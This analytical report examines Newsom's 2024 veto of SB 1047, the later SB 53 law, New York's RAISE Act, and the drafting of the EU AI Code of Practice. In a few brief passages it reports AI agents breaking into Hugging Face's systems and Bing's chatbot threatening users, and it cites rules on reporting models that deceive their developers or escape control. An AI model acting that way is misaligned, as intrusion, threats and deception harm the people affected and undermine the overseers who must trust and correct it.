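Mowshowitz thought a lower size threshold would obviously not have made Newsom more likely to sign the bill. A bill that covered smaller companies would have met more opposition. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which collected accounts from anonymous supporters of SB 1047, opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to large companies, and supporters had gladly given them. On this account, Newsom's later objection that the bill applied only to large models was an excuse.

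Some opponents of the bill took Newsom more literally. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon understood him to be objecting to rules about models' general capabilities rather than about how people use them. If that is right, Mowshowitz's question misses the point, because no threshold would have satisfied Newsom. His remarks at Dreamforce would also be consistent with the veto message, since a bill can burden some developers too much and still miss the most dangerous uses.

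Dean Ball, another critic of SB 1047, believed that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI more, but Ball disliked the focus on how AI is used. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned that officials find it too easy to add "yet another disclosure form, impact assessment, or box-checking requirement" to such rules. He gave the example of a California rule that businesses seeking state contracts must document all their uses of generative AI. Ball's objection is some evidence that Newsom did not simply copy the idea of regulating by use from the bill's opponents.

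Newsom's conduct is harder to reconcile with his objection to the bill's design, since a governor who likes a bill's aim but not its design can ask for changes. Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED, in *California Blinks*, that Newsom's office did not engage with his as the bill moved through the legislature. The same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks, and said he had offered several amendments to that bill. However, Wiener had an interest in describing the governor as unhelpful, and Newsom's staff may have seen no way to turn a bill about models into one about uses without starting again.

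In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses the amount of training computation to decide which models it covers, so it is unlikely that he objected to such thresholds on principle. But SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and he might have thought a crude threshold acceptable for lighter duties.

### Fear of losing the industry

Newsom had worried about rules slowing technology long before SB 1047. He attributes his interest in government partly to a San Francisco regulation that forced him to install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop, and in a 2013 book he called government's slowness to adopt new technology a big problem. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) reports that he also cited California's competitiveness when he rejected limits on driverless trucks. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible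 AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, which also criticizes the bill, says that Newsom had seemed to be signaling a veto for months. If so, lobbying in September probably made little difference to his decision.

The state budget gave him another reason to worry. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with the technology industry, and the state was trying to close a $56 billion gap over two years. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill if the industry behind the largest swings in that revenue opposed it. Because the industry's taxes pay for public services, a sincere forecast of harm to the public and a political wish to please the industry would both have led him to a veto.

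Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have decided that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing." A veto is safer only if the law's harms are more likely or larger than the harms it would prevent. In the first minimax regret example earlier, the veto was by far the riskier choice. Kousser's explanation is still psychologically plausible, because people would have quickly blamed Newsom if a company had moved to Texas after he signed the bill, but few would connect an attack in 2030 to a veto in 2024.

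Kohler and Klaus gave a reason to think the chilling effect would have been modest. People can already sue an AI developer who fails to take reasonable care and causes harm, so the bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty. But it would also have given the state a new power to take companies to court for refusing to test their models. Their argument is therefore stronger against the fear of liability for other people's misuse than against the fear of an active state regulator.

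Newsom did not always do what technology companies wanted. He signed 17 bills on AI that year, and he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors, which the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, opposed. But none of those laws restricted how companies build their most advanced models, and he may have thought California had the most to lose from restrictions of that kind.

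### Lobbying, friends and donors

The bill's sponsors attributed the veto to the tech industry's power. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety told White and Korte that supporters faced an industry "not used to substantive regulations."

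Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its most ever in a quarter there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). In 2024 as a whole, it spent more than in the previous 20 years combined (CalMatters, 2025). But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news outlets. Its filing for the quarter covers more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, and LAist noted that it does not break down the spending. If Google had divided the money evenly among 30 bills, it would have spent about $360,000 on SB 1047, and if it had put half toward that bill, over $5 million.

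Some opponents also knew Newsom personally. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of his, as a lobbyist, according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer opinion article attacking the veto. Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Benioff, who interviewed Newsom at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child, but reports of that conversation do not say Benioff asked for a veto.

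Access and donations do not show what changed Newsom's mind, or whether anything did. Conway also supported the political career of Wiener, who wrote the bill. The bill's supporters lobbied hard too. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Elon Musk supported the bill. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress denied that Newsom was too close to technology companies, saying the governor was mindful of how many Californians work in the industry and how much it contributes to the budget.

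Lobbyists can also succeed by persuading someone that a forecast is true. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most forceful critics, told Fortune (2024) after the veto, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." His predictions could still have been right, and a governor could believe them for good reasons. Newsom would have needed to check them with someone who had less at stake, but at the Dreamforce conference he was talking to the head of a large software company.

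### Congress and the presidency

Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. They argued that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call (2024), and that trying to do so could threaten users' privacy. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and a Newsom ally from San Francisco, also opposed the bill, and she praised him on X less than an hour after the veto.

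Many people thought Pelosi opposed the bill to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. A simpler explanation is that her district includes many AI companies and their employees. The rivalry would not explain Newsom's opposition, but he might have wanted to please Pelosi whatever her motive was, or he might have agreed with her.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Pelosi's statement and the congressional letter both cited Fei-Fei Li's *Fortune* article about the shutdown requirement. The blog also criticized both for not mentioning Li's startup, which Andreessen Horowitz had funded. Newsom could easily have counted Li, Pelosi and the eight representatives as separate authorities on open source, but part of their case came from Li's article, and repeating its forecast added little evidence.

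Newsom's national ambitions are the hardest explanation to test. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that offending technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone who may run for president in the next four to eight years. Newsom had no immediate campaign to protect, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate in 2024. But a future candidate would also want support from voters, unions and Hollywood. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, and most polls commissioned by supporters found majorities in favor. Ambition could therefore have led him to sign the bill, and it explains the veto only if he cared more about donors than about the bill's supporters. Even a candidate who cared only about his reputation would have had to guess whether a disaster or an exodus of companies was more likely.

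### His usual veto rate

Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that legislators sent him in 2024, or 15.7 percent, according to CalMatters (2024). His yearly rate in his first six years ranged from 7.9 to 16.5 percent, according to the California Globe. Someone who knew only that SB 1047 had reached his desk should therefore have started by putting the chance of a veto at about one in six. Bills that large companies and members of Congress oppose are a better reference class, or set of similar past cases, but nobody seems to have counted how often he vetoed those.

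California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but it had not done so since 1979. About 90 percent of the bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than that margin, but SB 1047 passed the Assembly with fewer than the 54 votes needed for an override. Newsom therefore had even less reason than usual to fear one.

Newsom's other vetoes also resemble this one. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he rejected Wiener's bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. Legislators had passed it 70–0 and 38–2. Newsom agreed that drug prices were too high, doubted that this plan would work, and told a state agency to propose a way to gather more data. The bill's sponsor replied that a study had already been done in 2020. Newsom followed almost the same steps with SB 1047, which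 suggests that his call for evidence was partly a habit, though it could still have been sincere in both cases.

### Evidence that could settle it

The best evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill would be the advice his staff gave him before he decided. If they had estimated how many companies might leave or stop releasing models, the forecast about industry would look more important. An early draft of the veto message might show whether the objection to the bill's focus on model size came first or was added after he had decided. Records of his calls in September could show whom he spoke to last, and a filing that listed lobbying spending by bill would at least show how much Google spent fighting this one. The published accounts instead rely on interviews, public remarks and spending totals that combine several bills.

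Later statements from his office have added little. Bob Salladay, a spokesman, told White and Korte that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and that California could both protect the public and foster innovation. Another spokesman, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that Newsom decides "solely on the merits of each bill." Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies but said it could still be "a win in the long run" if it led to a policy that protected the public and promoted innovation.

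## What changed after Newsom asked for better evidence?

One year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower safety law covering the same kind of AI models. Between the two decisions, a group of experts he had appointed published a report on how California should regulate these models. That year is a rough test of whether better evidence changes frontier AI law, with mixed results. The experts concluded that lawmakers can act on predictions without waiting for observed harm, and SB 53 follows much of their advice on transparency. But they did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or what a law would cost. Shortly before the final vote, legislators also dropped the bill's audits and cut its maximum penalty by 90%.

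### The expert report

Newsom chose three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, their task included "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which is close to the wording of the veto message. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on 17 June.

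Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recognized three kinds of evidence besides observed harm: comparisons with past cases, modeling and simulation, and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. The example supports their general point better than it supports forecasts about AI, because physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from theory, while nobody has a comparable theory that connects a model's test results to the number of people it might help to kill. Bommasani and colleagues called the methods for testing models "nascent and ad hoc."

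Their longest case studies were about tobacco, fossil fuels and the security of the early internet. In all three cases, early warnings proved right and governments acted late. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. A forecaster who wanted a reference class would also need the warnings that proved wrong, because three correct warnings out of four are much stronger evidence than three out of forty.

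The report's section on events since the veto comes closest to what Newsom had asked for. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one study. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biological threats "in the near future." In February, Anthropic had reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's forecast roughly came true within three months, although Anthropic gave no number and judged its own threshold.

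These were forecasts of what models would be able to do. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them, someone would also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse a model, how often the safeguards would fail, and how many attackers would succeed at the other steps of an attack. The experts did not attempt this. They reported that some researchers thought the less established risks were decades away while others expected large-scale harm within months, and did not say which view was more likely. Nor did they estimate how much any law would reduce the risk or how many companies it would drive away. Newsom received a useful summary of recent progress, but no estimate for any of the four quantities he needed in 2024.

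They also declined to argue for or against any bill. Their recommendations were mostly about getting more information:

- Companies should publish more about their safety practices. In a 2024 index of transparency at major developers, the average score for explaining how they reduce risks was 31 percent.
- Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of a ban or a lawsuit, since many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of work.
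- Whistleblower laws might protect employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to. The list of incidents should start out narrow, so that important reports do not get lost.
- Lawmakers should not rely on a compute threshold alone. It works best as a cheap first filter to find the developers who need closer attention.

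The last recommendation only partly supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The experts agreed that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but added that developers know the amount used early and outsiders may be able to check it, whereas nobody can measure a model's actual effects on society until people are using it.

### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

The experts entered an existing dispute. In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the 17 authors, including Li, later worked on the California report. A similar text from Stanford RegLab, a research group, warned that passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good.

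They proposed that researchers first list the risks of AI and study the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Researchers would then list possible policies and write a blueprint matching them to different conditions in society. Such a blueprint could have helped Newsom decide in advance what evidence would lead him to sign a bill.

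Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the phrase implied the bill had no evidence behind it. The most thorough reply was *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025), which argued that a lack of evidence can be a reason to pass a law, depending on what the law does.

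Their argument depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. When scientists understand a risk poorly, a ban may be a mistake, so it can make sense to wait. But duties to test, document and report produce the missing evidence, so uncertainty is a reason to impose them sooner.

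The case for starting with process rules depends on whether companies' reports are honest and early enough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI models will cause $2 billion of harm, and that a strict law costing $100 million would prevent all of it. Passing the strict law now prevents an expected $200 million of harm, so it is worth $100 million on average. Suppose instead that legislators pass a reporting law that costs $5 million, and add the strict law only if the reports reveal the danger. If the reports always reveal it in time, this approach is worth $185 million on average, because the state pays for the strict law only when it is needed. If they reveal it only half the time, the value falls to $90 million, slightly less than that of passing the strict law immediately.

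Casper and his co-authors also doubted that existing evidence was neutral. Companies choose what to publish about their own systems. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and a long period without accidents can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the one that killed its crew. Casper and his co-authors also pointed out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties do not refute the call, but legislators would have wanted to know about them.

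They were less persuasive when they compared critics of SB 1047 with defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. They printed a passage from Representative Lofgren's letter to Newsom beside 1965 congressional testimony on smoking and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invited readers to guess which was which. The similarity shows that people have used this language to delay good laws. But anyone opposing an unnecessary law would also say there was too little evidence for it, so readers still have to look at the evidence.

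Some researchers doubt that forecasts can help with the worst risks. Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 call, and Sayash Kapoor have written that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past cases to calibrate against. If they are right, no expert group could have given Newsom a reliable number. But a governor who vetoes a bill still acts as if the probability is low enough to accept or the bill would not lower it much.

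By mid-2025, the two sides had moved closer together. That July, all 17 signers of the call published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025) in *Science*, joined by Cuéllar, Chayes and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report. They wrote that disagreement among experts could prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Greater transparency had already been one of RegLab's priorities, so this was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. The remaining disagreement is about costly rules such as a ban on releasing dangerous models. Casper and his co-authors accepted that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone such rules, though not a decisive one.

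Under their distinction, SB 1047's requirements for protocols, audits and incident reports were process rules, while its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was substantive. Someone who accepted their argument and thought the evidence of danger was thin could have asked Newsom to veto the bill because of the release ban and sign the rest a year later.

### What SB 53 requires

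SB 53 is close to that second bill, although it also lacks the audits. It began in early 2025 as a proposal on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the computing cluster from SB 1047. Wiener added the main safety rules in July, after the experts had published their final report. The best record of what happened next is the 11 September staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

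The law's strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer," one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which may be dangerous even before public release. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic information, such as a model's intended uses, but they must still report incidents.

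| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or expensive fine-tunes | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Bargaining raised the revenue limit from $100 million. The experts had warned against limits based on company size. |
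| Safety plans | Write and follow a protocol, publish a redacted copy, take reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan of the company's own design | Report, which emphasized transparency |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban | Unclear. The experts neither proposed nor opposed a ban. |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe their use of outside evaluators | Bargaining, against the report's advice on independent checks |
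| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability for harm caused by AI | Unclear. The experts did not ask for its removal. |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Bargaining cut the maximum from $10 million. |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public can also report | Report for public reporting, bargaining for a narrower list of incidents |
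| Whistleblowers | Protected employees who reported violations | Protects employees responsible for safety risks | Experts supported protection; bargaining removed contractors. |
| Updating the definitions | State agency would reset the compute thresholds | Department of Technology advises, and legislators decide | Report for regular updates, bargaining for the loss of the attorney general's power to make them |

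The evidence for bargaining is fairly direct. Committee staff listed the late amendments and wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," although they did not say who had asked for each change. The evidence for the report's influence is that staff quoted the report and that the timing of Wiener's additions fits, but this is weaker than it looks because SB 1047 already included written safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. In most of these cases, the experts gave legislators a better argument for an idea they already had.

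Audits are the clearest test of the report's influence, because the experts had argued that companies' claims need independent verification, an approach they called "trust but verify." SB 53 originally required audits from 2030, but even this delayed requirement was dropped during negotiations. California kept the duty to publish, but the state has no regular independent way to check whether what companies publish is true. The law bans materially misleading statements, and whistleblowers may reveal some false ones, but both safeguards depend on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and speaking up.

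The lower penalty is also likely to change how companies behave, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. CalChamber and two technology associations nevertheless called it excessive for "a possible paperwork error." SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own plan, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less. Companies must publish and justify changes, which makes it more embarrassing to weaken a plan, but a company that starts with a vague plan will have little to change.

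Incident reporting may have lost the most value as a source of evidence. Under the final text, a developer must report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. This partly follows the experts' advice to start with a narrow definition. But accidents without injuries are usually more common, and a forecaster estimating how often AI systems escape control could learn far more from a hundred harmless cases than from one fatal case. The law does require reports when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

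By a rough count, SB 53 fully meets 6 of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues proposed for gathering evidence. Those six cover basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, whistleblowers and incident reports. It partly meets two others, on outside assessments and public access to documents. It does not require developers to register their models or document how they would shut them down.

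### Who changed position

The most important change was in Newsom's position, but it is hard to tell what mainly caused it. By September 2025, he had the report and a much weaker bill, and the federal government had withdrawn President Biden's executive order on AI. His veto message had cited federal work on AI safety as a sign of progress. When he signed SB 53, he said California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards," as quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025).

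The experts had written that evidence of danger from weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. If that evidence had been the main reason Newsom changed his mind, he should have been willing to sign a bill at least as strict as SB 1047. The bill he signed had no audits, no release ban and lower penalties, which suggests that the lower cost to companies mattered more. The report favored transparency, so it could also have convinced him that a different kind of rule was better. That would explain the missing release ban reasonably well, but not the missing audits.

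Newsom's office did not present his decision to sign SB 53 as the result of a forecast. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised that the law would both "boost innovation and protect public safety." It gave no figure for either benefit, much as both sides had done in their claims about SB 1047. Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

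Anthropic moved from cautious approval to full support. In 2024, it had told Newsom only that SB 1047's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. In 2025, it endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. It predicted that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might reduce their safety and disclosure programs to compete. As with SB 1047, Anthropic already had a safety policy, so complying would cost it less than it would cost some of its competitors.

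Business groups changed their positions less. CalChamber and its two allies opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, and they thanked Wiener for his changes. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it outright. CalChamber's main complaint had become that the bill left out small developers, and it quoted the expert report's warning that companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful and potentially risky models. A year earlier, its economic study had warned that SB 1047 would burden startups. A trade group can consistently want light rules that apply to everyone, but CalChamber argued for covering small companies while also asking for smaller penalties and more time to correct violations.

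Both sides quoted the experts selectively. CalChamber cited their warnings about company size and sensitive disclosures, while Wiener's office cited the passage on growing evidence of danger. The state Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is poor evidence that senators had changed their minds, because they voted before Wiener added the safety rules. People also still made confident claims about the effects of regulation. In Wiener's press release, the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, claimed that smart guardrails "don't slow innovation" and instead "supercharge it."

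### New York, Congress and OpenAI

New York is a useful comparison because its governor did not start by demanding a new study. Legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required safety plans and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly committee's comparison of the two bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

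California and New York both started with a $10 million maximum for a first violation and ended with $1 million. Separate estimates of what it takes to deter a large AI company could have produced the same figure, but New York probably copied California. Copying also reduced the differences between state laws that companies had complained about. Concessions explain Hochul's signature better than a new forecast or an incident does, although the evidence is the content and timing of the amendments, and she may have had other reasons.

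In Congress, the main question was whether states could regulate AI at all. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove its own version from the bill. Supporters of the moratorium had predicted that many different state laws would slow American companies competing with China. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year compromise but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected.

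Her objection concerned existing harms and had little to do with the catastrophic risks behind SB 1047. The 99–1 result also overstates opposition to a moratorium, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted with the majority once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is good evidence that the proposal had lost in that form, but not that 99 senators had rejected the forecast behind it.

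OpenAI's position shows how hard it is to separate the effect of incidents from a company's earlier interests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, about two months after its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI had already argued in its 2024 letter against SB 1047 that the federal government should write the rules, and a national law could replace stricter state laws. A better test of how far OpenAI had moved is whether it would support national rules that left California's and New York's laws in force.

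## How did rival predictions shape the EU Code of Practice?

Predictions changed some of the Code's wording, but its expert drafters responded more often to the limits of the AI Act or to pressure for a compromise. Unlike Newsom, who could only sign or veto SB 1047, the drafters could revise individual clauses, and they explained many of their changes in notes printed beside them. In the clearest case of a forecast changing the text, they deleted a clause after participants predicted that it would lead company lawyers to restrict research on systemic risks. They also asked companies to make their own forecasts.

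### How the drafting worked

The four working groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical protections, and internal company governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired the group on technical protections. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California expert report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Main duties |
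|---|---|---|---|
| November draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 |
| December draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 |
| March draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 |

The number of duties fell partly because the drafters merged them, so the final Code is not necessarily half as demanding as the November draft.

After each draft, the working groups met online and participants sent written comments. The chairs also held workshops for model providers and briefed EU governments and the European Parliament. They received 354 written submissions on the November draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and 336 on the December draft. They published the December draft only 21 days after the deadline for comments, so they would have had to read about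 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. They warned that some clauses were unchanged only because the drafters had not worked on them yet, so an unchanged clause in December is weak evidence that the drafters had rejected the objections to it.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code of Practice. The March draft came out about three weeks late, and the final Code missed the deadline by ten weeks, which left companies 23 days to read it before their duties under the Act began.

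The Act also restricted the chairs to explaining the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so they could not add or remove any. A participant who disliked a clause could therefore argue either that it would have bad effects or that the Act did not allow it. The legal argument was often easier to make because it required only the text of the Act and no evidence about the future.

Forecasts could influence the Code's drafting in more ways than they could influence Newsom's decision on SB 1047. Someone who feared that a testing duty would delay new models could propose that the Code exempt models similar to existing ones. Legislators could amend SB 1047 until late August 2024, but by September a Californian with the same fear could only ask for a veto.

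### What each side predicted

Industry groups mostly called the drafts too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters gave in too easily to technology companies, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the Code would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. He also made the legal argument that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had acted on similar concerns in 2024, when it kept a new model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable rules.

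On 3 July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the European Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. They predicted that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI developers and industries that wanted to use AI. The Commission refused the next day. Like the opponents of SB 1047, Kaplan and the companies did not estimate how much investment Europe would lose or how many products would never launch there.

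The European Commission predicted the opposite in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, writing that signatories would have "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways. Both predictions could be right, because they compare the Code with different things. Suppose a provider would spend €6 million a year complying through the Code, €10 million complying without it, and nothing if the AI Act did not exist. The Code would save the provider €4 million a year, consistent with the Commission's prediction, but the Act would still cost it €6 million. The companies that wanted a two-year delay were making a forecast about the Act, so better drafting of the Code could have met only part of their objection.

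Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought big companies could mostly meet the December draft's heaviest requirements, though he had concerns about the draft, as he explained in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. His judgment was easier to check than Kaplan's because it concerned a particular text and group of companies.

Critics on the other side predicted harm from what the Code left out. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission about the treatment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights. They warned of severe disruption to Europe's economy and democracy if leading providers enabled foreign interference or contributed to discrimination. Like Newsom's veto message, their letter was vague. They did not say how likely such disruption was,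 or how much a duty to assess these risks would reduce them.

### The list of systemic risks

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The drafters had to turn this definition into a list of risks that every signatory must assess. The table shows how the list changed.

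| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required, for large-scale attacks | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control over models | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
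| Manipulation | Required, including disinformation | Required, if large-scale and harmful | Required | Required |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Example to consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) allowed signatories to look for risks beyond the required list but did not oblige them to. The December draft would have required them to consider further risks, including major accidents, privacy violations and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The March draft made considering those further risks optional and moved discrimination to a secondary list.

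The main argument against including discrimination was legal. Small models and simple statistical programs also discriminate, so the risk is not clearly specific to the most capable models. The AI Office pointed out, in a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), that the definition of systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. It suggested that some of the list might belong in its own guidelines. Benifei and his colleagues could reply that the Act's definition names fundamental rights, so a voluntary document should not make them optional.

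The drafters published the criteria behind their December list: how fast a harm would spread, whether it could be reversed, whether a few people could cause it, whether major international reports recognized it, and whether companies or researchers had already shown that it could be tested for. None of these criteria directly concerned how likely the harm was, although the chairs wrote elsewhere that signatories should interpret the list in light of both probability and severity.

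The criterion about existing tests gave companies some influence over the list even without lobbying, because the risks they had already chosen to study were more likely to qualify. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the finished safety chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices". A rule based on current practice is easier for companies to follow, but it can miss a risk that nobody knows how to measure yet.

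The EU drafters kept loss of control on their list of risks and dropped discrimination, partly because other EU laws already cover discrimination. A list based on observed evidence would probably have been different. Courts and researchers have documented discrimination by automated systems for years, while nobody has yet seen a catastrophe caused by loss of control over an AI model. In California, opponents of SB 1047 had argued for dealing with demonstrated harms before hypothetical ones.

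A forecast could still have helped with the legal question, because a risk can also be systemic when a model reaches many people. A model that screened 2 million job applicants a year and wrongly rejected 1 percent of them because of their ethnicity would harm 20,000 people a year, far more than a biased program at one company would. An estimate of how many employers were likely to rely on the same few models would have strengthened or weakened the case for including discrimination. The chairs' explanation of the December list contains no such estimate.

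### Outside evaluation

The November draft would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for all models with systemic risk. The AI Office or a private evaluator could do the testing. But the chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

According to the chairs' summary in the December draft, providers objected that there were still too few qualified evaluators, that testing could become an approval companies needed before every release, and that it might be an unnecessary burden. Other participants wanted stricter rules and saw mandatory outside testing as essential.

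The chairs chose a middle course in the December draft. A signatory would need outside evaluators for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A signatory that searched in good faith but found no qualified evaluator could assess the risk internally and explain why.

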